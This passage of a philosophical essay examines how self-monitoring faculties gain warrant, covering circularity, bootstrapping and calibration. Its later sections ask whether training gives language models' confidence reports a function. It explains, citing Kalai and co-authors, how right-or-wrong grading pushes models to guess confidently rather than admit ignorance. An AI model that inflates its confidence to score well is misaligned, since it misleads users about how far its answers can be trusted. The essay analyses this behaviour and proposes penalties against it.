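| Natural selection | Never; her children's monitors could be the first to have it |
| Trial-and-error learning | Once she relies on her sureness because doing so has paid off |
| Garson's differential retention | Once an accurate habit has outlasted a less accurate one |
| Organisational theory | Once accurate verdicts have helped to maintain her, and the monitor persists partly for that reason |

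Simple reliabilism isn't in the table because it doesn't require a function. It grants her warrant on Monday evening.

None of these theories specifies how many successes are enough. Graham requires only that the feedback loop occur regularly enough not to be accidental. This vagueness is tolerable, since many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. It is more troubling that nothing in her has to change when she crosses the boundary. If quick names were a good guide from the start, a month of feedback may leave her monitor as it was. If lightning then makes a copy of *her*, the copy will be just as accurate as she is, but its monitor will have no function. Requiring only a short history therefore doesn't explain why the duplicate had to wait at all.

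Gloria's clock suggests an explanation. Suppose she starts comparing it with the church bells every day and would reset it if they disagreed. After a while, it is no coincidence that the clock is right, even if she never has to reset it. Feedback can do the same for the duplicate, because she would have stopped trusting quick names if they had kept turning out wrong. So there is a principled difference between a monitor that merely happens to be accurate and one that persists because it was accurate, even though there is no exact moment when the first becomes the second. The reliabilist can reply that this difference explains *why* the duplicate is reliable but does not make her any more reliable.

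### The cost of a shorter history

James Taylor posed the problem as a dilemma in the 1990s. If proper function requires a designing process, whether intelligent or mindless, then cases like Swampman are a problem for proper functionalism. If it doesn't, proper functionalism hardly differs from reliabilism. Boyce and Moon accept the first option and deny that Swampman knows anything. Graham tries to avoid both problems by requiring a history but allowing it to be short, so his view matches reliabilism on almost any accurate monitor that has been in use for a while.

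The organisational theory may eventually imply, as reliabilism does, that Plantinga's Sam has a warranted belief. Sam has a brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. Suppose the belief sends him to a doctor, who can't remove the lesion but prescribes a drug that keeps him alive. A year later, the process that produces the belief persists partly because the belief was true and Sam acted on it. The organisational theory seems to give that process the function of producing a true belief. Boyce and Moon report a similar suggestion from Graham about Liz, a character of Tolly's whose colour vision becomes twice as precise after some blows to the eyes. If feedback explains why the changes in her visual system persist, they could acquire the function of producing true beliefs. So the malfunctions that were supposed to refute reliabilism may produce warranted beliefs, though later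 than a reliabilist would say.

The two views still disagree about Vicki in her vat, whose senses were once reliable but no longer are, and about the duplicate on Monday evening. For most other people, a short history makes little practical difference. The corrections that give the duplicate's monitor its function are also the best evidence that the monitor is reliable, and a reliabilist would want to see the same record of corrections.

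## Using evolution to vouch for one's own faculties

A monitor can be reliable, and have the right history, even if its owner has never thought about either. But suppose the woman reads books about human evolution and argues, "Natural selection kept my faculties because they were reliable, so I may trust them." She relied on her eyesight to read the books, her memory to keep track of earlier chapters, and her reasoning to draw the conclusion. If those faculties were unreliable, neither her understanding of evolution nor her argument would be worth much.

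### Assuming the conclusion in practice

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. He mentions evolution as possible support, but he starts with a simple check of perception's track record. You believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and he checks by looking. He is then using sense perception to test sense perception. A photograph doesn't help, because somebody has to look at it. The successful predictions our senses help us make don't help either, because somebody has to observe that they came true.

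Suppose Alston checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs and finds that 97% are true. If he concludes from this track record that perception is reliable, his argument is *epistemically* circular. *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* defines such an argument as one that concludes that some source of belief is reliable and supports this with premises that the same source produced. The argument is not *logically* circular, as "p, therefore p" is, because its premises are about goldfinches and the like, and none of them is the claim that perception is reliable.

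The woman's argument is epistemically circular if it covers all her faculties. It is much less circular if it covers only people's memory for names. A biologist could study how that ability evolved without recalling anybody's name, so a defect limited to names wouldn't affect the evidence. Alston calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic, and for them circularity seems unavoidable.

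Alston thinks that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. *Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* points out that every step in a track-record argument looks fine once we grant that the sampled beliefs are true. Alston holds that we can be justified in granting this before we have any view about whether perception is reliable, because the experience of seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify the belief that a goldfinch is there. Some philosophers reply that the experience justifies nothing unless we also have a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. But the same reasoning seems to require a third belief, that the combination of the experience and the second belief is reliable. Alston concludes that something has to justify beliefs without a further belief about its reliability, and that it might as well be the experience.

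Alston still isn't satisfied with this result, because a fortune-teller can also say that if her crystal ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. He compares the result to being offered "a stone instead of bread", since people who ask whether a source is reliable want to know which sources they can trust. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, turns the difficulty into a dilemma. If the premises are easy to justify, almost any source can be used to support its own reliability. If justifying them requires evidence that the source is reliable, the argument needs its own conclusion as a premise and becomes logically circular.

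### Two arguments from evolution

Machuca, in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, constructs a pair of arguments that share two premises:

1. Evolution through natural selection shaped the ways in which we form beliefs.
2. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction.

The debunking argument's additional premise is that false beliefs can be as useful for survival and reproduction as true ones, and its conclusion is that we aren't justified in believing our faculties reliable. The vindicating argument's additional premise is instead that beliefs that mostly track the truth are more useful than those that don't, and its conclusion is that we are justified.

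The debunker learned about evolution through the faculties she is attacking. If her conclusion is correct, she has no good reason to accept her premises, so the argument defeats itself. The vindicator relies on these faculties to defend their reliability, so her argument is epistemically circular. Machuca suggests that people who accept evolution and think hard about it may have to choose between these two failures, and that suspending judgement about the reliability of our faculties then looks like the only rational response.

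This moves too quickly from two bad arguments to suspended judgement. The debunker's extra premise and the vindicator's are compatible, since false beliefs can sometimes be as useful as true ones even if true ones are more useful on the whole. The failure of an argument for a belief matters only if the belief depended on that argument. If a man sends off a DNA test to prove that he and his sister are related, and the laboratory loses the sample, he has no new reason to doubt that they are. Likewise, the woman trusted her eyes long before she read about evolution, so the failure of the vindicating argument gives her no new reason to doubt them.

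The debunking argument is more of a threat, because an argument that defeats itself can still do damage. Suppose a doctor tells the woman that she has swallowed a drug that ruins people's reasoning. She concludes that she shouldn't trust her reasoning, then notices that she used her reasoning to reach that conclusion. It would be foolish of her to decide that her reasoning is fine after all. Machuca quotes Plantinga's description of a naturalist in this position. The naturalist doubts her faculties, so she doubts the argument that made her doubt them, so she trusts them again, and then the argument convinces her again. Plantinga says that after a few rounds we might give up.

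But the naturalist's doubt is unanswerable only because she doubts everything at once. The evidence about evolution supports more limited doubts, such as doubts about people's flattering views of their own abilities. These are not self-defeating, because a psychologist can discover that people overrate themselves without trusting anyone's self-rating.

Someone who follows Machuca's suggestion and suspends judgement about all her faculties can't trust the reasoning that led her to do so. Machuca accepts this. He says that he is only drawing out what follows from his opponents' standards, and that he himself suspends judgement because that is how he happens to react. He can't say whether it is the correct response. His position is consistent, but it gives no reason to suspend judgement to someone who never thought she needed a non-circular argument to trust her faculties.

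Machuca's complaint about his opponents' motives is harder to answer. He thinks they accept some circular arguments only because they want to avoid scepticism no matter what. One of them, Andrew Moon, admits he is uncomfortable using his memory to conclude that his memory is reliable, but says he can tolerate this because scepticism would be worse. Machuca answers that when two views are both objectionable, we can decline to accept either. He is right that this defence of circular arguments depends on how implausible scepticism is, and so gives someone who finds scepticism plausible little reason to accept them.

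### A fuel gauge that scores 100 out of 100

Jonathan Vogel devised a case in which circular reasoning seems to make knowledge far too easy to gain. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Roxanne believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing that it is reliable, though it is. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this 100 times, she has recorded 100 correct readings out of 100, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

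Vogel calls this *bootstrapping*. Every step seems acceptable under simple reliabilism, because her eyesight, the gauge and her induction are all reliable. She would then know that the gauge is reliable without ever looking in the tank.

Her record is in fact worthless as evidence. She compares each reading with a belief that she copied from that reading, so the two are bound to match. If S is the score of 100 out of 100, then

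P(S | the gauge works) = P(S | the gauge is broken) = 1.

A broken gauge, such as one stuck at "full", would also have scored 100, so by Bayes' rule the score doesn't change the odds that the gauge works. A passenger who thought there was a 50% chance that it worked before reading Roxanne's notebook should still think so afterward.

A reliabilist can object that Roxanne has learned more than her score. If the gauge works, she has also learned how much fuel was in the tank on 100 occasions, and a match between the readings and the actual fuel would be excellent evidence that the gauge is reliable. But she would have written the same 100 lines if the gauge were broken, so the notebook can't help her tell whether it works. According to *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity* (2013), reliabilists could admit that their theory allows such reasoning and argue that it is less bad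 than it seems. That is hard to believe, because the method would certify any gauge.

Stewart Cohen thinks the problem extends well beyond reliabilism, to any theory that rejects the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even this principle is too weak, since Roxanne might gain knowledge from the gauge and knowledge of its reliability at the same moment, when she finishes her notebook. To exclude her procedure, we would have to require that she know *first* that the gauge is reliable. She could meet this requirement by checking the gauge with a dipstick. But nobody could meet it for every source, because finding out that a source is reliable requires already knowing some truths, which must themselves come from a source. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and it leads to scepticism.

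Barnett instead thinks it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source about *anything*, and that appealing to it about its own reliability is only a special case. Roxanne therefore goes wrong at her first reading, when she concludes that the tank is full. This explains why the other 99 readings don't improve her position. But it doesn't settle which sources are questionable. If our senses count as questionable until we have independent evidence for them, we face the problem of the criterion again.

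### Trust before doubt

As Machuca explains it, Michael Bergmann's view is that epistemic circularity is harmful if a person seriously doubts the source, or should, and otherwise harmless. In one of Bergmann's examples, a sceptical argument has persuaded Tom that his senses may be unreliable, so he needs evidence that doesn't come from them. In another, Becky has never doubted her senses but is curious about how she came to think them reliable, and she discovers that she used them to reach that conclusion. Bergmann thinks this discovery need not worry her.

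Bergmann's main argument is that nearly everyone is committed to allowing some circularity of this kind. If some beliefs are justified without being inferred from others, people can use them to reach justified conclusions about their source. Denying that any beliefs are justified without inference leads to the view that no belief is justified, which he finds much harder to accept than a little circularity.

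On his view, the woman's evolutionary argument can help her understand why her reasoning works if she has never doubted it. But it can't restore her confidence if she has just heard about the drug, because she would need that same reasoning to follow the argument.

Machuca objects that Becky might well start to doubt her senses when she notices the circle, as philosophy students often do. He also argues that if scepticism is so implausible that Becky shouldn't doubt, then Tom shouldn't either. Bergmann can accept the point about Tom, since Bergmann's test covers doubts people actually have as well as doubts they ought to have. Even if Tom's doubt is a mistake, he can't remove it with premises he no longer believes.

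Roxanne is a harder case for Bergmann, because she knows nothing about her gauge but doesn't doubt it. Bergmann could say that she *should* question it, since gauges often fail and she could easily check this one. That seems right, but his distinction then depends on what people ought to doubt, which is what he and the sceptic disagree about.

Plantinga thinks that trust in one's faculties needs no argument. He follows the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes whether or not he is. For Plantinga, a person whose mind is working properly believes that her faculties are reliable without inferring this from anything, and she is entitled to do so until she acquires a defeater.

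This avoids the circle because it involves no argument that could be circular. It also fits ordinary life, where people trust their eyes for years before anyone asks them why. But a person's trust has warrant only if her faculties work properly and aim at truth, a limitation Alston noticed in his own view. It also applies much better to trust in memory as a whole than to specific beliefs about oneself, such as being good with names, which nobody has to take for granted.

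### Examining a mind with that mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, also thinks that people can't step outside their own minds. But in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well it works in practice and on which problems. Evolution gives him reasons both to doubt it and to trust it. Selection fitted human brains to life on the savanna, not to mathematics, but it would quickly have eliminated minds that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before.

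He imagines asking such minds why they keep using a rule that has never worked. They would answer that it has never worked before, which under their rule is a reason to expect it to work now. Their rule supports itself as well as ours does, so the fact that a way of thinking supports itself is no sign that it is any good.

Yudkowsky distinguishes between refusing to question an assumption and continuing to question it with the best methods one has, even if those methods depend on the assumption. "What else could I possibly use?" he asks. If he handed the question to a computer program, he would still be the one deciding to trust it. He also thinks that a good loop of justification comes with a believable explanation of how the mind came to match the facts. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet supports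 itself, but there is no reason why its contents should match any real atoms. There is more reason to expect a brain that evolved among real objects to match the facts.

Somebody who doubts all her faculties will also doubt the evolutionary account of them. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an answer for her, and says that no argument could persuade a rock. He also admits that he relies on common sense to tell good loops from bad ones, and that a determined person could call a scrap of paper with "Trust me" written on it a reflective loop.

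He adds to Plantinga's view the advice to keep looking and to change any principle that fails by one's own standards. He observes that religious people sometimes lose their faith because their prayers go unanswered, even though they are still judging with the minds they already have. This kind of inspection is circular, but it could still count against the belief being inspected, whereas Roxanne's notebook couldn't count against her gauge.

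### Checks that can fail

Suppose Roxanne buys a dipstick. If her gauge works, it will agree with the dipstick 95% of the time, and if it is broken, 30% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2, and each disagreement divides them by 0.7/0.05, or 14. If she starts at even odds, three agreements raise the probability that the gauge works to about 97%, whereas a disagreement on the first try would lower it to about 7%. By contrast, the entries in her notebook could not raise the odds, because no entry could have lowered them.

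She still needs her eyes to read the dipstick, but the check only has to be independent of whatever might be wrong with the gauge, not of all her faculties.

Independence comes in degrees. Suppose that, instead of using a dipstick, she fits a second gauge to the same float in the tank. Two working gauges always agree. If the first gauge is broken, there is an 80% chance that the fault is in the float, and then the second gauge will make the same mistakes. Any other fault will eventually make the gauges disagree. However long they agree, the odds that the first one works can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. Someone who checks a childhood memory by asking her brother may be in this position if they both learned the story from their mother.

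An argument from evolution can also test one's reliability if it is narrow enough. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured accurate beliefs about one's own strength, and in some models it does not. The woman's argument for all her faculties at once could hardly have shown that they were unreliable, because if they were all bad, she might have misread the same books and reached the same conclusion.

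### Correcting confidence by its record

In 2009, Sherrilyn Roush proposed a rule for deciding what to do with the results of good checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* presents it alongside several rivals.

Let P(q) be someone's confidence in a claim q. A natural principle, sometimes called Self-Respect, is

P(q | P(q) = x) = x.

In other words, on the supposition that her confidence in q is x, her confidence in q should be x. This leaves no room for the thought that her confidence is too high. Roush's solution is to add information about the person's *calibration curve*, which gives the objective probability y that q is true when her confidence in it is x. If PR stands for objective probability, her rule is

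P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

So if the woman learns that claims like this one are true 75% of the time when she is 95% confident, she should lower her confidence to 75%.

Suppose her friend checks 120 names in a staff directory, 40 at each of three levels of confidence.

| Confidence she stated | Right out of 40 | Confidence she should adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 75% |
| 80% | 28 | 70% |
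| 60% | 26 | 65% |

Her highest confidence falls by 20 points and her lowest rises by 5, so just being less sure of herself would have been the wrong correction for some names. She also has to know how confident she originally felt, because that determines which row applies. If she treated her new 75% as another feeling and corrected it again, she would be using the table wrongly.

She may not fully trust the table, since 40 names is a small sample. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the first row is accurate and a 20% chance that she is well calibrated at that level. Her confidence should then be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.79.

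Roush derives the rule by assuming that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability and satisfy the Principal Principle, which requires her to match her confidence in a claim to what she takes its objective probability to be. With the further assumption that a rational person should revise her beliefs by conditioning on what she learns, the rule also specifies how she should change her confidence.

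The curve is specific to one person and one claim, but in practice nobody can check the same claim 40 times, so the woman has to assume that other names are a good guide to this one. She must also assume that the curve still holds in her present circumstances.

Someone also has to mark the answers without relying on her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He reviews his diagnoses, counts each one as correct because he feels confident of it, and concludes from his excellent record that he is reliable. As with Roxanne's gauge, he is using his confidence to test itself.

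Even a perfect curve improves calibration but not discrimination. The woman now gives the right figure for the 40 names at the top of the table, but she has no better idea which 10 are wrong.

### What it takes to endorse a judge

Abram Demski has proposed a condition for treating someone else's opinion as a guide to the facts. Let P₁ be the beliefs of one judge and P₂ the beliefs of another. The first endorses the second about X if

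P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin, and only Bob looks at it. Alice is 50% confident that it landed heads. She endorses Bob's beliefs about the coin if she would adopt his level of confidence, whatever it was, on learning it. For example, she would become 98% confident on learning that he is 98% confident. She needn't think he is infallible, only that he is better informed than she is and that his figures can be taken at face value.

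If both judges are the same person at the same time, the condition becomes Self-Respect. A more useful comparison is between the woman's raw feeling and her considered opinion, which takes the friend's table into account. When she feels 95% sure of a name, her considered confidence in it is 75%, so she doesn't endorse the feeling. But if she follows Roush's rule and replaces each feeling with the figure in the last column, she endorses the result.

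Demski also uses the idea to compare judges. If Alice endorses both Bob and Carol, but would ignore Bob once she had heard from Carol, she trusts Carol more. He expected this relation to put judges in a consistent order, but a reader found a counterexample. Yves and Zoe each try to report how a coin landed. Yves is right 75% of the time and Zoe 99%. Xavier knows nothing about the coin, but he can tell whether Zoe has made a mistake. Someone who hears from Zoe and Yves should follow Zoe, and someone who hears from Yves and Xavier should follow Yves. But someone who hears from Zoe and Xavier should not always follow Zoe, because when Xavier reports a mistake, the coin landed the other way. Like a monitor, Xavier can improve on the best informant available even though his reports alone reveal nothing about the coin.

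The condition depends on interpreting the second judge, which is why Demski puts quotation marks around P₂(X) = p. Alice has to translate something about Bob, such as a remark or a nod, into a degree of confidence about the coin. The woman likewise has to treat her feeling as about the name, not just about how easily the name came to her.

More importantly, the condition takes the first judge's beliefs as given. It defines trust in a source but doesn't settle whether the source deserves that trust. Demski uses a separate word, "legitimate", for ways of thinking that reliably tend towards the truth, and he accepts that what people endorse may not be legitimate. For example, a fortune-teller can endorse her crystal ball, and Roxanne endorsed her gauge before checking it.

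## Does training give an AI system's self-assessments a function?

The woman's friend corrected her confidence by looking names up in a directory. Engineers correct AI systems in a similar way, except that a computer does the checking and repeats it a huge number of times. If a history of corrections can warrant a person's confidence, perhaps it can also warrant a chatbot's when it writes "I am 90% sure". That depends on whether training gives anything a function, and on what the corrections rewarded.

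### How training works

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the passage, and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them.

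In the first phase, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage from a huge collection of text and predicts the next word. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes how the system compares its prediction with the actual next word, calculates a *loss*, which measures how bad the prediction was, and adjusts its weights to reduce the loss. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give the example of "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", after which training makes "way" more probable as the next word.

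These adjustments aren't random. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if the weight were slightly larger, and applies the rule

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

If a larger weight would mean a larger loss, the slope is positive and the weight goes down. This is gradient descent.

The second phase, fine-tuning, makes the model more useful in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A separate model learns to predict their rankings and gives each new answer a score, the *reward*. Training then adjusts the language model again, this time to raise the reward.

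### Is this selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to natural selection to give an AI system's weights a function. On their view, the function of a particular configuration of weights is the role it played in lowering the loss. They note one important difference, that mutations are random and changes to weights are not. But they don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

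Natural selection keeps a variant after it has succeeded, whereas gradient descent gives a weight a new value because a calculation indicates that the value would help. This difference matters because the new value has no record of success at first, which makes a single adjustment more like design than selection. But training recalculates the adjustment to every weight at each later step, and a value that made predictions worse would soon change again. Late in training, a weight stays roughly where it is because moving it would raise the loss. By then it has a record of success, and its stability resembles the maintenance selection that preserves useful traits in a species.

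Training also adjusts a single network rather than choosing among many, so it isn't selection on theories that require copying. Even on Garson's theory, which allows retention without reproduction, the competing items would have to be the connections inside the network. Nicholas Shea's account fits more easily. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three kinds of process that Shea thinks can fix what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an individual, and learning from feedback. Training is plainly learning from feedback. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière were unsure whether models undergo the right kind of selection, but thought learning might be enough. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they have since described training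 as a form of selection through learning.

The label matters less for warrant than whether something persists because of its past success. Training seems to preserve some features of a network for that reason, but not all of them. A weight that makes no difference to the loss may stay near its random starting value, and a pattern that helps with one task can have side effects that never helped with anything. Suppose researchers find a state inside a model that is usually present when the model's answer is wrong. It could be a monitor that training preserved because it detected errors, or a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat.

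### Functions tied to words and functions tied to the world

If training gives a language model functions, the obvious one is to predict the next word, which concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and ask whether a model also has ultimate functions that involve the world, such as describing it correctly. They think fine-tuning can supply these when people rank answers for truthfulness, because success then depends on how things are in the world. They are more cautious about pre-training, but suggest it may supply such functions in limited domains like games.

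Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They report that researchers could still read the state of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to match a different position, the model's predictions changed accordingly. Tracking the board therefore seems to be part of how the model predicts moves.

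Goldstein and Levinstein extend the point beyond games. Some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook, so training for prediction could select for states that track the world. Wilkins and Griffiths similarly argued that true belief could be a means to fitness rather than an alternative to it.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pre-training can do this. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything. A model trained on it would presumably still predict the next word well and write convincing new passages. The example shows that a model can predict well without tracking the world, but tracking the world may still have helped models predict real texts. A selected-effect function depends on what actually explained success. If a model lowered its loss on real game records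 by tracking the board, then tracking the board helps explain its success, even if another model could have done well on meaningless strings.

Grindrod also finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has meaningful states. He argues that it is a relatively marginal procedure and that models like GPT-3 were already impressive before it. A selectionist can reply that even a short history of selection can give something a function. The size of the procedure matters less than whether success at telling the truth explains why some state of the model persists.

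A more serious problem is that the people who rank answers can reward only what they *believe* to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If the raters share a mistake, they will reward answers that repeat it. The model is then in the same position as Proust's brain in the lab, where scientists told it that it was right whenever a name came quickly.

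Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about truthfulness, reliability doesn't follow. They say that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has a function of this kind, so a model could have the function of writing true sentences and still write many false ones.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) questions whether a history of selection can explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu argues that teleosemantics assumes the system is already organised to use some of its states as representations. A network can compress patterns in its training data without using the result in a way that depends on what the result is about. On this view, we would need to know how a model uses a state that accompanies its errors before calling that state doubt.

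The sentence "I am 90% sure" may have a meaning even if nothing inside the model does. Grindrod derives this from Millikan's account of language, on which words and grammatical forms persist because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, persist partly because they give hearers true beliefs. The words a model produces belong to the same lineage as human uses of them if their usefulness helps explain why the model produced them. Grindrod thinks it does, because that usefulness shaped the texts the model learned from.

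So if a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", the sentence can have its ordinary English meaning, and it can be wrong. But that meaning comes from human speakers, and the success of their reports is no evidence about the success of the chatbot's. Similarly, the marks on a thermometer mean degrees because of how people have used such marks, but that is no reason to think a particular thermometer works.

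### What the designer intended

People also give tools functions by making or using them for a purpose. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* alludes to this idea in its subtitle with the phrase "design intention". Unlike Grindrod, it denies that a model's uses of names continue human chains of communication, but it still allows that the model's sentences can be true or false.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) develops a general account of this kind, on which an AI system has the "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if training only rewarded it for predicting words.

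Engineers don't write the inner workings of a network and mostly don't know what its parts do. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts therefore can't get functions from the engineers' intentions. The reply draws an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last, and the minerals contribute to that. Similarly, a part of a network has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function, even if the engineers don't know about it.

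The account allows for malfunction and error, as selected functions do. Its main supposed advantage is that it fits the aims of researchers who study a model's internals, since they usually want to explain how the model performs the tasks people use it for now, not the tasks it performed in training. This is a reasonable argument about explanation, but it helps little with warrant, because intending a system to do something doesn't entail that it has succeeded at it. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot will tell users how confident to be in its answers. On this account, the chatbot has that function as soon as the company announces it, before it has given any accurate confidence estimates. Plantinga had to add reliability as a separate condition for the same reason.

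A part of the network gets a deployment function only if it contributes something. So if a state inside the chatbot has the function of helping it report its confidence accurately, that state does help. But finding out whether any state has this function requires testing the chatbot, and the test is then the evidence of reliability.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) say that an AI system's purpose could come from its designer's intention, from whatever promotes the system's own "survival" (suitably reinterpreted), or from the purpose of the people and the AI system taken together. They suggest preferring whichever source lets the system's interpreters gain the most knowledge, but don't choose one themselves.

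Their imaginary program SmartCredit shows how a designed function can differ from a selected one. A bank uses SmartCredit to assess whether applicants are creditworthy. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against people from one neighbourhood. Scores that repeated the prejudice would have lowered the loss. The program's designed function is to assess creditworthiness, but training selected for agreement with the assessors.

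### Scores that reward honest probabilities

What pre-training selects for depends on the loss, which is usually −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If q is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if q is 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

Consider a simple case with two outcomes. An event has probability p, and a forecaster states a probability q. Her score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so her expected score is

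S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this function is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / [q(1 − q)].

The denominator is positive, so the score rises with q while q is below p and falls once q is above p. It is highest at q = p, so she does best by stating the true probability.

The squared-error score gives the same result. Here the forecaster loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

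p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She controls only (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected result, and a score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

Some natural-looking scores lack the property. Suppose a forecaster who reports probability q earns q points if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. If her own probability p is 0.8, she expects 0.2 + 0.6q points, so she maximizes her expected score by claiming to be certain (q = 1).

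| Stated probability when p = 0.8 | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Simple score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | −0.64 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Proper scoring rules reward discrimination as well as calibration. If the woman states 80% for each of her 100 recollections, she is calibrated, and her average squared error is 0.16. If she states 90% when she feels sure and 40% when she feels unsure, it falls to

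0.8 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12.

Training with a proper scoring rule puts stronger pressure on an AI system's stated confidence than selection puts on the confidence of a forager deciding whether to trust a vague memory of a fruit tree. Selection could improve the forager's choices while leaving her overconfident, but a proper scoring rule penalises overconfidence directly.

There is therefore a good case that pre-training selects for accurate probabilities, but they are probabilities about text. Suppose that 70 out of 100 passages that begin "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible". The best probability for "visible" is then 0.7, even though the claim is false. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 mathematical framework deliberately makes a similar simplification. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework counts any statement in the distribution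 of documents as a "fact", so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

### Why guessing pays

A model with accurate probabilities can still make false statements, because it also has to choose words. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in training. An accurate forecast would spread the probability over 365 dates. If the model states one of them, it will almost certainly be wrong, and its answer may not show that the date was a guess.

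In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and co-authors show that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

A model could instead write "I don't know", but Kalai and co-authors argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing raises the average score whenever there is any chance of being right, so developers who train or choose models for high scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

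Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. The instructions state a threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, with the penalty |
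|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |

Since "I don't know" still earns 0, a model should now answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The penalty would also change the woman's best strategy. Under right-or-wrong grading, she earns 80 points if she gives all 100 names and 72 if she gives only those she feels sure of, so she does better by ignoring her doubts. With the penalty, she earns 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points for giving every name and 72 − 8 × 3 = 48 for giving only the sure ones. Rewarding her with right-or-wrong grades would therefore train her to stop using a good monitor.

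With a single fixed threshold, however, the penalty can leave confidence inflated, as in the forager's case, because the model can compensate with a higher cut-off. If the threshold varies from question to question, the model has to compare its chance of being right with each stated threshold, and inflated confidence lowers its score.

### A word's probability and the sentence "I am 90% sure"

A language model can express confidence as a number in two ways. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it can write a sentence such as "I am 90% sure". Pre-training treats the "90" as one more word to predict.

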